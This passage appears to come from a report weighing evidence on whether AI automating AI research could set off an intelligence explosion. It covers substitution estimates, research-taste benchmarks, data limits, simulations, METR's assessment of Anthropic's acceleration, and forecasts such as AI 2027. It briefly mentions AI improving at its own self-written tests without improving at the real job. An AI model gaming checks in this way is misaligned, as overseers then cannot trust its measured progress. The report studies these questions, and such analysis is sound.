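The estimate of σ uses 27 observations, each covering one laboratory (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek) in one year between 2014 and 2024. Computing became far cheaper relative to researchers in that period, so the question was how much more computing the laboratories used per employee.

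The first version of the estimate uses raw computing power as the input and gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. When wages doubled relative to computing prices, laboratories used about six times as much research computing per employee, so labour and computing power look like good substitutes.

In the second version, the input is the number of experiments a laboratory can run at nearly the scale of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive, even though computing became cheaper. This version gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

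Both versions fit the data closely. Wages, computing prices and the size of training runs mostly followed steady trends, so the 27 observations contain little information about which of them drove the laboratories' choices. Adding the size of training runs to the calculation clearly changed σ, which should not have happened if the first version were right.

The second version has a worse problem, which is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing. They took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every laboratory and year. This assumes that the number of large experiments is constant. It also puts the size of training runs on both sides of the equation, which helps explain the close fit. They acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong". The 2024 ratio is also in doubt, since Whitfill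 and Cunningham cite a later estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs 10%.

The first estimate is also less secure than it looks. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as similar, but when they calculated computing prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89 (standard error 0.10), which is below the threshold.

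*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also finds the evidence mixed. On the limited data available, a software explosion looks impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they do.

Randomised trials like those Ho and Whitfill proposed would be expensive, so Whitfill and Cunningham also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The survey would work better if it asked about larger increases. If labour and computing power matter equally, doubling the researchers raises research effort by 33% when σ is 0.5 and by 46% when σ is 2, and few managers could tell those apart. With ten times as many researchers, effort would rise 1.8-fold when σ is 0.5 and 4.3-fold when σ is 2.

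### Getting more from each experiment

A laboratory that learns more from each experiment can do more research on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu allow for this in their second version by including the skill of predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, but they assume that AI is no better at this than people are.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured a related skill, "experimental research taste", which is the ability to design informative experiments and interpret the results. They wrote eight AI research problems, in areas such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models, and kept them unpublished so that no model could have seen the answers. The person or model under test only planned experiments and drew conclusions, and the same AI coding agent ran everyone's experiments. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. At least two of the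 24 recruited experts tried each problem, and the best expert attempt became the baseline. If that expert took 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20 hours, the model's "compute multiplier" was 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the best models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14.0 months before. But the quality of their final results, relative to the expert's, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can be real, because a small improvement late in a project may take many hours of experiments, so a slightly better researcher can save a lot of computing power. The multiplier is the right measure when computing power is scarce, but the quality of the results is a better guide to what the research would achieve.

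The problems were much tidier than most research because each attempt quickly received an automatic score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but four problems are too few to establish the size of the drop. They also did not test the choice of which problem to work on. Every experiment ran on a single chip, so the results cannot show whether improving the largest models requires experiments at nearly the same scale, which is where Whitfill and Wu's two versions differ.

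Other features of the test may have held the models back. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, so a company could afford to give the AI far more time to think. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. This is weak evidence that AI lacks originality, because the experts' submissions had no new components either.

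### Whether training data will run short

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that models become good at whatever they can practise, and that for most jobs no record of practice exists. Programmers leave their work behind as text, but for most other jobs the internet contains descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

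AI in a closed data centre could write its own tests, but Reed expects it to get better at the tests without getting better at the job. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Reed notes that on one well-known programming test, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted.

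Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports further practical obstacles. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI models, says that designing security environments requires expert attackers, who are in limited supply. Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, AI companies would need months of recordings, and their first attempt to use them would fail.

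Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data will slow progress but probably won't stop an acceleration. Automated researchers could look for a learning method that needs as few examples as people do. A network trained on chess is poor at Go, but the same learning method mastered both games, so a method that AI discovered in a data centre would probably work elsewhere. AI companies also have plenty of access to AI research, the only skill the software loop requires.

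Forethought still expects two difficulties. First, companies have so far improved their data largely by drawing on human expertise, and AI that surpasses the experts would have to create better data from scratch. Second, models learn today's methods from millions of posts and programs written by people, but no such examples would exist for a method that AI had just invented.

Forethought expects these delays to lengthen every step by about the same proportion. Suppose successive steps would have taken 12, 9 and 7 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 13.5 and 10.5 months, and progress still accelerates. But if the delay grew from 50% to 100% and then 200%, the steps would take 18, 18 and 21 months, and progress would stop accelerating. Forethought's best evidence for a small effect is that data in many fields is already close to the level of human experts, and software progress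 may not have slowed there. Nobody has measured whether the percentage delay would stay constant beyond that level.

Data could also affect r itself. Whitfill and Cunningham cite an argument that most of what researchers count as algorithmic progress is progress in data. If a third of past efficiency gains came from human expertise, and nothing replaced that expertise when it ran out, an r of 1.07 would fall to about 0.71, which would end the acceleration rather than delay it.

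Reed's argument is strongest for skills like running a company, where only real-world results can show whether a decision was good, and weakest for AI research, where developers can often test an idea by experiment. AI could therefore improve quickly at software while the need for data from real use holds back its other abilities. Whitfill and Cunningham call this "narrow" acceleration and think it more likely in the near term than "broad" acceleration.

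### Why an explosion needs both capability and efficiency

Many models of the software loop start after AI has taken over all research. Tadepalli models the period before that, when people still do the tasks that AI cannot. In this model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a given set of chips does on those tasks. The numbers of human researchers and chips are fixed, and σ now describes how easily one research task can replace another.

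The table applies Tadepalli's formula to a company with 100 human researchers and a σ of 0.61. It gives the company's total research capacity, counted in human researchers.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Chips supply the work of 1,000 people | Chips supply the work of 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 430 | 550 |
| 90% | 1,100 | 6,800 |

Capacity can't keep growing for long if AI only becomes more efficient or only learns to do more tasks. If AI can do only half the tasks, making it ten times as efficient raises capacity by little more than a quarter, because 100 people still have to do the other half. If the chips supply the work of 1,000 people, capacity can't exceed that of 1,100 people, even if AI learns to do every task, because the same chips have to cover more tasks.

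An explosion is possible while people still do some of the research, provided their share shrinks quickly enough. With σ at 0, having people do a tenth of the work would limit the company to ten times the capacity of its human staff, as in the arithmetic of the 100-day project. With σ at 0.61, the limit is about 370 times, and it rises as the human share shrinks.

Tadepalli therefore has two conditions, each in the form of a return to research that must exceed 1. Efficiency returns are simply r, with research staff as the input. Capability returns are the rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks, divided by staff growth times (1 − σ). The two conditions need six inputs:

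| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth per year | 2.5-fold | 1.5- to 7.5-fold |
| Research staff growth per year | 2.4-fold | 1.9- to 3.2-fold |
| Growth of METR's time horizon per year | 6.9-fold | 4.8- to 10.6-fold |
| Software's share of horizon growth | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 |
| Distribution of task lengths (k) | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 |
| σ between research tasks | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |

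Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli uses the time horizon to infer the share of the work that still needs people. The input k describes how much working time goes into tasks of different lengths. With k at 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI do 60% of the work that still needed people. Only growth in the time horizon due to software counts, because the chips are fixed.

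At the central values, efficiency returns of 1.07 barely meet their condition, while capability returns of 3.45 seem to meet theirs easily. But k comes from only 15 test tasks longer than four hours. If Tadepalli fits it to tasks longer than one hour instead, k is 0.52 and capability returns fall to about 1.4. Setting σ to 0 has almost the same effect. Either change alone leaves capability returns above 1, but the two together reduce them to about 0.5, which an analyst who varied one input at a time would miss.

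### Varying all the inputs at once

In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a random value for each input from its range, runs the model, records the result and starts again. One draw might combine fast efficiency growth with slow hiring and give returns of 1.5 and 2. The next might give 0.8 and 3. Only the first counts as an explosion, because both returns must exceed 1. In a good simulation, analysts state the range and source of each input, account for inputs that rise and fall together, and identify the input that most affects the result.

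Tadepalli ran 200,000 draws. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. The median capability return was 2.01, below the central estimate of 3.45, because the central values of k and σ are in the upper parts of their ranges. The case for capability is therefore weaker in the simulation than in the central estimates.

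The 49% is the share of draws that ended in an explosion. The draws came from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, which is noisy and comes from past AI development. Tadepalli warns against reading the figure as the probability of an explosion.

Those choices greatly affect the result, as three defensible ways of weighting the four sources for efficiency growth show. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the falling cost of running models, which puts efficiency returns above 1 in 56% of draws. Equal weights would lower that to about 42%. Leaving out the lowest source, which counts only improvements that do not depend on scale, would raise it to about 70%.

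Running more draws does not correct for factors a model omits. Tadepalli's model ignores limits on experiments, so its 49% figure is too high if Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right. Other omissions could make the figure too low. The model assumes people always keep some share of the tasks, so it cannot describe fully automated research. If AI became better than any human at choosing research directions, the model would also count this only as greater efficiency on that task.

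Tadepalli draws the six inputs independently. Slow hiring raises both returns, which the simulation captures by using the same staff growth in both conditions. But it does not link efficiency growth to software's share of horizon growth, though both depend on how fast algorithms improve. If Tadepalli has underestimated that speed, both inputs are probably too low. Linking these inputs would make the two conditions hold or fail together more often. If the conditions still held separately in 56% and 85% of draws, they would hold together in 41% to 56%. The dependence between the conditions therefore matters, but no more than the choice of weights.

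### Finding the input that matters most

Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs the uncertainty comes from. Tadepalli calculated how much of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs would disappear, on average, if researchers learned the true value of one input. Learning efficiency growth would remove 45%. An explosion occurred in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Learning the growth of research staff would remove 11%, and each of the other four inputs 2% or less. Learning all five inputs other than efficiency growth would remove only 24%, so better measurements of efficiency growth would be the most useful.

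The elasticity σ accounts for only 2%, but this does not show that the dispute over computing power is unimportant. Sensitivity analysis can rank only the inputs that a model includes, and in this model σ concerns research tasks and there are no experiments.

The ranking also depends on the ranges. For efficiency growth, Tadepalli averages the error margins of the four sources but leaves out the disagreement between them. The lowest of the four estimates, about 9% a year, has a sixth of the weight, but the simulation almost never draws a value that low, so the 45% is probably an underestimate.

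Jaffe and Sherburn show how much a single input can change a forecast. The AI Futures Model, from the AI Futures Project, includes a "taste-only singularity", in which better research taste is enough to make each doubling of research speed arrive sooner than the last. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, assumed that taste doubles about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. When Jaffe and Sherburn replaced that with their own measurement of 4.6 points, the share of simulations with such a singularity rose from 51% to 88%.

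But their measurement has a 95% interval of 3.1 to 8.8 points, which includes Kokotajlo's value. The change from 51% to 88% therefore comes from switching between two values that the data don't clearly distinguish. Drawing a new value from the whole interval in each simulation would carry that uncertainty into the forecast.

Whitfill and Cunningham's model is just as sensitive to its inputs. They calculate that an acceleration can sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch index raises research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from a model about 16 points above those of early 2025, which works out at 9% a point. Whitfill and Cunningham think fourfold is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported 1.4-fold to twofold gains, which the same calculation converts to 2% to 4% a point. At those rates, the loop would have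 to be about four to seven times as strong to sustain an acceleration, a range that overlaps with Naam's estimate of five to ten.

These calculations leave out improvements in research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn added them and found that a fully automated laboratory would sustain an acceleration across most of the range that Whitfill and Cunningham consider plausible for the returns to better AI researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, the laboratory would sustain an acceleration only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. AI companies could find both shares in their accounts but have published very little about either.

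## Testing whether progress has accelerated

A feedback loop strong enough to matter should eventually make measured progress speed up, whatever the true values of r and σ. Looking for that speed-up avoids much of the guesswork about inputs. But test scores are noisy, only a few companies make leading models, and progress can speed up for reasons unrelated to AI doing research.

### Choices to make before looking at the data

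Growth that is steady on one scale accelerates on another, so the analyst has to choose the scale first. Most analysts use the Epoch Capabilities Index or the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and treat a straight line on either as steady progress and an increase in slope as acceleration. The tests behind the scale also need to stay the same. METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the trend as somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. Even with the new tasks, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 2.3 times the central estimate. If the horizon doubles every seven months, as it did in METR's original data, that margin equals more than eight months of progress.

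The baseline matters as much as the scale. Suppose an index rises by 10 points a year in 2022 and 2023, and by 20 points a year from 2024 to 2026. An analyst could truthfully report that progress in 2026 was a third faster than the average of the previous four years, or that it was no faster than in the previous two.

A common mistake is to notice a bend in a graph and then test for a break at that point. If the trend had not changed and an analyst ran independent tests at 20 dates, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%. The analyst can avoid this problem by taking the date from an outside event, such as the release of the first reasoning model. The analyst can also simulate many records with no break, find the largest bend in each, and count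 how often it is at least as large as the observed one.

The combined revenue of several companies can accelerate even when no individual company's growth does. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up partly because Anthropic became a larger share of it. For example, if one company earns 90 and another earns 10, and the first grows threefold every year and the second tenfold, their total grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third.

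### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The best-fitting break in the trend was in April 2024, when the slope became 90% steeper. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024.

A line with a break will always fit past data at least as well as a line without one, so a better fit proves little. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore judged curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. It compared eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola with a mathematical singularity. The analysts fitted each curve to only the early AI models, measured its errors on later ones, then added one more model to the early group and repeated this. They decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months. They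 dropped the observations one at a time to check that no single model determined the ranking. They also prepared the data in four ways, one of which prevents a faster release schedule from looking like faster progress.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: Epoch's index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index that the analysts built from mathematics tests. When these three measures were taken together, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast. However, several other accelerating curves did well on each individual measure. The data are good evidence that progress departed from the old straight line, but much weaker evidence about whether it sped up once or is still accelerating.

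The fourth measure came from WeirdML V2, a test in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. A single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a real change in trend. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics, so a claim that AI in general sped up in 2024 goes beyond the evidence.

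Epoch AI also can't separate the causes of the acceleration, because within a few months companies began to use more reinforcement learning, use more computing power on each answer and train models to reason at length before answering. Hardly anyone attributes the acceleration to AI systems doing research, because the coding agents of 2024 were too weak to speed up research much. The rate of progress can therefore nearly double without a self-improvement loop, so a steeper line alone doesn't prove that AI caused the second doubling, at Anthropic.

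### METR's measurement at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on an assessment inside Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and had access to scores of unreleased models, data on training compute and staff numbers, and records of how much the company used its own AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but received free use of the models, mostly for data analysis.

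METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on the company's own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

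The 95% interval covers only part of the uncertainty. When METR varied the analysis, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and when it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that the estimate for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's early scores understate how good its models were, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

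Part of the case for acceleration also depends on models that outsiders have never used. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published an acceleration of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Those models make it hard to argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump, with the same slope before and after it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi, points out that one could argue this from public models alone.

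The data may also reflect both a jump and a steeper slope. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data quite well. This matters for forecasts because a jump from one unusually large model adds to the past year's total but won't necessarily happen again. On METR's trend the index rises by about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. With dprkay's multiple, it would now be rising by about 25.

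### One late catch-up or a new acceleration?

After METR's report came out, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread opened in 2024. When the companies are analysed separately, the 2024 break appears in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's. OpenAI then led the field for a while, so its speed-up looked like everyone's. Anthropic's scores bent upwards only in late 2025, by a similar factor of about two, and the trend was roughly straight before and after. In this explanation, each company sped up once, rather than progress at the leading edge doubling twice to become four times as fast. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI.

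METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but this doesn't refute nostalgebraist, because a company can adopt a better training method without buying computing power any faster. METR also accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, which is when the slope changed.

Data from other companies would help show whether Anthropic's speed-up came from AI assistance or from catching up. Rivals that rely on agents just as heavily should also show a second speed-up if AI assistance was the cause, but not if Anthropic was catching up. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers gives some support to the catch-up explanation, but it isn't conclusive because it includes Anthropic's models. A continued rise in Anthropic's slope would be evidence against a catch-up, which should happen only once.

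Even if AI caused the speed-up, two straight lines are weak evidence of a self-sustaining loop. A tool that doubled the speed of research once, and never improved again, would produce the same bend. Evidence of a self-sustaining loop would require a slope that keeps rising as each better model is used in the research.

### How METR assigned the credit

METR guessed that most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, is due to AI. This figure is a judgement, since there was no comparison case of Anthropic working without AI. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute. It had interviews and surveys consistent with AI doubling the pace, and internal data on how much staff used their models. It also learned that AI sped up the work mainly as an assistant and could not yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

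If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the extra speed is 0.9 of the old rate. Crediting AI with 80% of that gives 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, and everything else about 1.2 times. If AI's share were half, AI alone would have made progress 1.45 times as fast. This calculation mixes two periods, because it applies AI's 80% share in October 2026, after that share had grown, to the speedup for the whole year since October 2025.

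Outsiders can redraw the graph of benchmark scores, as dprkay did, but they can't check most of the reasoning about causes. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as more data arrived and was not confident in its latest view.

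Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster. That motive is reasonable, but the public then has to rely on METR's judgement. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities.

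uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints, in German, METR's own reasons for doubting its estimate of the acceleration. The acceleration could be smaller if Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, if causes other than AI matter more than METR thought, or if progress on easily checked tasks exaggerates progress elsewhere. It could be larger if some growth rates have risen again recently, or if the index understates gains in real-world impact. METR's staff initially expected diminishing returns to prevent a large speed-up, so they were not looking for evidence of one.

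In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, which outsiders could not see, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, thought it more likely too high than too low, and considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. With uncertainty this large, nobody could tell 1.97 from 2.1, so "about two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

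### What workers say and what trials find

METR's 2025 trial gave it good reason to distrust what people report about their own productivity. In the trial, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted that AI would cut the time by nearly 40%.

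The result applies to the tools of early 2025 and to programmers with years of experience on the same code, and it is a poor guide to the agents of late 2026. METR could not simply repeat the trial, because the design depends on people being willing to work without AI. As agents improved, developers increasingly declined to take part or held back the tasks they least wanted to do by hand. Suppose AI saves a developer 60% of the time on half of her tasks and nothing on the other half. If she withholds the first half, the trial will find no benefit. It also becomes difficult to measure the time spent on each task when one person supervises several agents at once. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) discusses its newer data on developers as part of its search for better ways to assess acceleration.

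One alternative is to study what people ask agents to do. METR's *Notes*, a page of rougher research updates, describes Amy Deng's analysis of 5,305 records of METR's technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. She looked for an upper bound on the gain from using the agent. Estimates based on how long the same work would have taken by hand tend to overstate the gain, because people give an agent many small jobs that they would otherwise have skipped.

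Anthropic's staff give much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. *wunan's Shortform* discusses an earlier survey of heavy users in which the median answer was twofold and the mean was above threefold, so a few very high answers must have pulled up the mean.

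METR treated the 12-fold figure as very weak evidence. Correcting for overconfidence would close only part of the gap between that figure and METR's doubling. The programmers in the 2025 trial overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5, and the same error would reduce 12 to 8. The larger part of the gap probably comes from the difference between one person's output and a company's progress. In the formula from the previous section, if labour and computing power start out equally important, 12 times the labour raises research effort 1.8-fold when σ is 0.5 and fivefold when σ is 2. So even if every employee were right, the polls would be about as consistent with METR's doubling as with a much larger acceleration.

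### A review of survey evidence

Anthropic had already relied on a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, where it argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In May, METR criticised the survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

A single answer matters in a small survey. If 15 people reply and all say no, the result is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with up to 18% of the wider staff thinking yes. If 150 people replied and all said no, that limit would be 2%. METR also objected that the argument itself overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research long before automating all of it.

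METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this conclusion on other evidence, such as its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. It judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to support that conclusion. This is a useful example for reviewers, who can accept a claim without accepting the argument for it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* took account of Anthropic's planned changes, but noted that the company's case still relied substantially on non-public evidence.

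### Code, discoveries and speed records

Counts of code don't rely on opinion, but analysts have to convert them into estimates of research productivity. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, METR researcher Thomas Kwa applies standard economic assumptions to Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code. He argues that coding agents alone probably make the company's researchers more than twice as productive, and notes that others at METR disagree.

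How much extra code increases research output depends on how code combines with the rest of the work. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and staff used to spend half their time on each, even instant coding could only double the output of both. An eightfold rise in code rules that out. Either researchers now use code in place of other work, or much of the extra code is worth little. If output followed the square root of the product of code and other work, and other work stayed the same, eight times the code would mean 2.8 times the output. But one reader of Kwa's post described testing far more product ideas and finding good ones about as often as before, in which case the true gain is close to zero.

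Measures of AI use have the same weakness. Li and colleagues cite OpenAI's count of 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work in its research organisation by mid-August 2026. A day of agent work might replace a day of a researcher's time or a few minutes, and OpenAI's computing power was growing in the same period.

Discoveries are a more direct measure of progress than benchmark scores. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs of a faster rate. These records don't depend on a company's own benchmarks, but the measured rate depends on what counts as one discovery and when companies publish. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, and withdrew three manuscripts the next day after someone found a sign error. Counting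 manuscripts instead of families would nearly double the apparent jump. On either count, a single release would look like a sudden acceleration even if the work had taken months.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time, gives clearer evidence. Because the target stays the same, a faster record directly measures better software. In April 2026, METR classified the contributions as human or agent work, which is more informative than asking a company's staff how much AI helped. But a small model costs little to train, so agents can try many ideas on it. A large agent share of the contributions would not show that agents could find improvements that appear only in training runs costing millions of dollars. The contest also gets harder as easy time savings run out, so steady record times could hide growing help from AI.

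### How long an acceleration can stay hidden

On METR's figures, the new trend pulls ahead of the old one by about 14 points a year, or 3.5 points in the first three months. The ranges Epoch AI gives for individual models are usually wider than 3.5 points, and the range for Claude Opus 4.5 spans 6. An analyst working in early 2026 could not have distinguished a steeper trend from one model scoring high by chance, even with access to all the scores.

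Li and colleagues worked out how severe this problem is in an ideal case. In their model, improvements arrive at random times and each one multiplies software quality by the same factor. An observer who sees every improvement has to decide whether they keep arriving at a constant average rate, which gives exponential growth, or whether each one makes the next arrive sooner, which leads to a mathematical singularity. The observer knows the starting rate and exactly how strong the acceleration would be. The only obstacle is chance, because a few short gaps in a row can also occur when the average rate is constant.

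Call the acceleration ℓ, the amount by which each improvement raises the logarithm of the rate. After n improvements, the evidence is roughly proportional to ℓ²n³. It grows with the cube of n because later gaps differ more from the steady pattern than earlier ones, and there are also more of them. With a 5% risk of error in each direction, the number of improvements needed approaches

n = 3.19 / ℓ^(2/3)

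as ℓ becomes small. An acceleration one eighth as strong therefore takes only about four times as many improvements to detect.

The table applies their model to a growth exponent of 1.39 and a starting pace that would double software quality every 4.5 months. The last two rows use the approximate formula.

| Each improvement adds | Improvements needed | Total gain by then | Expected time left before the singularity |
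|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 512-fold | 1.7 of 19 months |
| 10% | about 30 | 17-fold | 6 of 17 months |
| 1% | about 130 | 3.6-fold | 10 of 17 months |

If progress comes in many small steps, an observer can recognise the acceleration with more than half the expected time remaining. If it comes in doublings, software is already about 500 times better by the time the evidence is good enough, and less than a tenth of the expected time remains. People outside an AI company see a few major models a year, so their situation is closer to the doublings case. Staff who see each small improvement are closer to the small-steps case and could detect an acceleration much sooner. This is a strong argument for letting outside reviewers see internal research data as well as finished models.

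Real observers have a harder task than the one in the table. If they don't know the starting rate, they probably need about 1.6 times as many improvements, based on calculations by Li and colleagues, who have not proved this. If they don't know how strong the acceleration might be, no fixed number of observations is enough, because the acceleration could be too weak to detect with that many. The error rates also assume a single decision, so someone who repeats the test after every new AI model will raise more false alarms unless they require stronger evidence. But a real observer may also have evidence that the statistical model leaves out, such as records of who or what came up with each improvement.

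The months in the table illustrate the mathematics and are not a forecast of AI development. They do show how waiting for proof can leave too little time to respond. Suppose a government needs 12 months to put a response in place and wants a 95% chance of finishing before the singularity. In the version where each improvement is a doubling, it has to start while the next doubling is expected to take at least 5.6 months. The example begins with doublings of 4.5 months, so a government that started then would already have less than a 95% chance of finishing in time.

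## Judging dated forecasts, scenarios and expert opinion

Proof of an acceleration may arrive too late to act on, so governments and companies have to rely partly on forecasts. The best-known recent one is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that Kokotajlo and Lifland published with colleagues at the AI Futures Project in April 2025. In it, AI becomes able to replace human programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent later that year. The team published the model behind these dates, revised it several times and graded their own predictions, so readers can check this forecast far more thoroughly than most.

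### What a scenario can show

Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the AI 2027 team knew of no good scenario that tried to follow events all the way through. Writing one tests an idea. For example, an author who gives a company ten times as many chips in June has to explain how it got the money and electricity for them by May, and may discover that the story doesn't work. If it does work, the author can answer anyone who thought the outcome impossible.

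A coherent story can still be very unlikely, since a story in which progress stalls in 2027 can be just as coherent. Detail makes this easy to forget. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often rate a detailed story as more likely than a vaguer one, even though the vaguer one must be true if the detailed one is.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI forecasts, called AI 2027 a work of fiction. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he accepted that the story was conceivable but thought events were vastly more likely to go differently. He is right, but the same is true of any detailed story about the future, even an undramatic one. His point is therefore a good reason not to expect these particular events but hardly any reason to doubt a fast takeoff in general.

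The year in the title also misled many readers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, 2027 was the year Daniel Kokotajlo thought most likely, while his median had already moved to 2028. The most likely year and the median can be far apart. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the other half thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the event has a 75% chance of coming later.

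### The model behind the date

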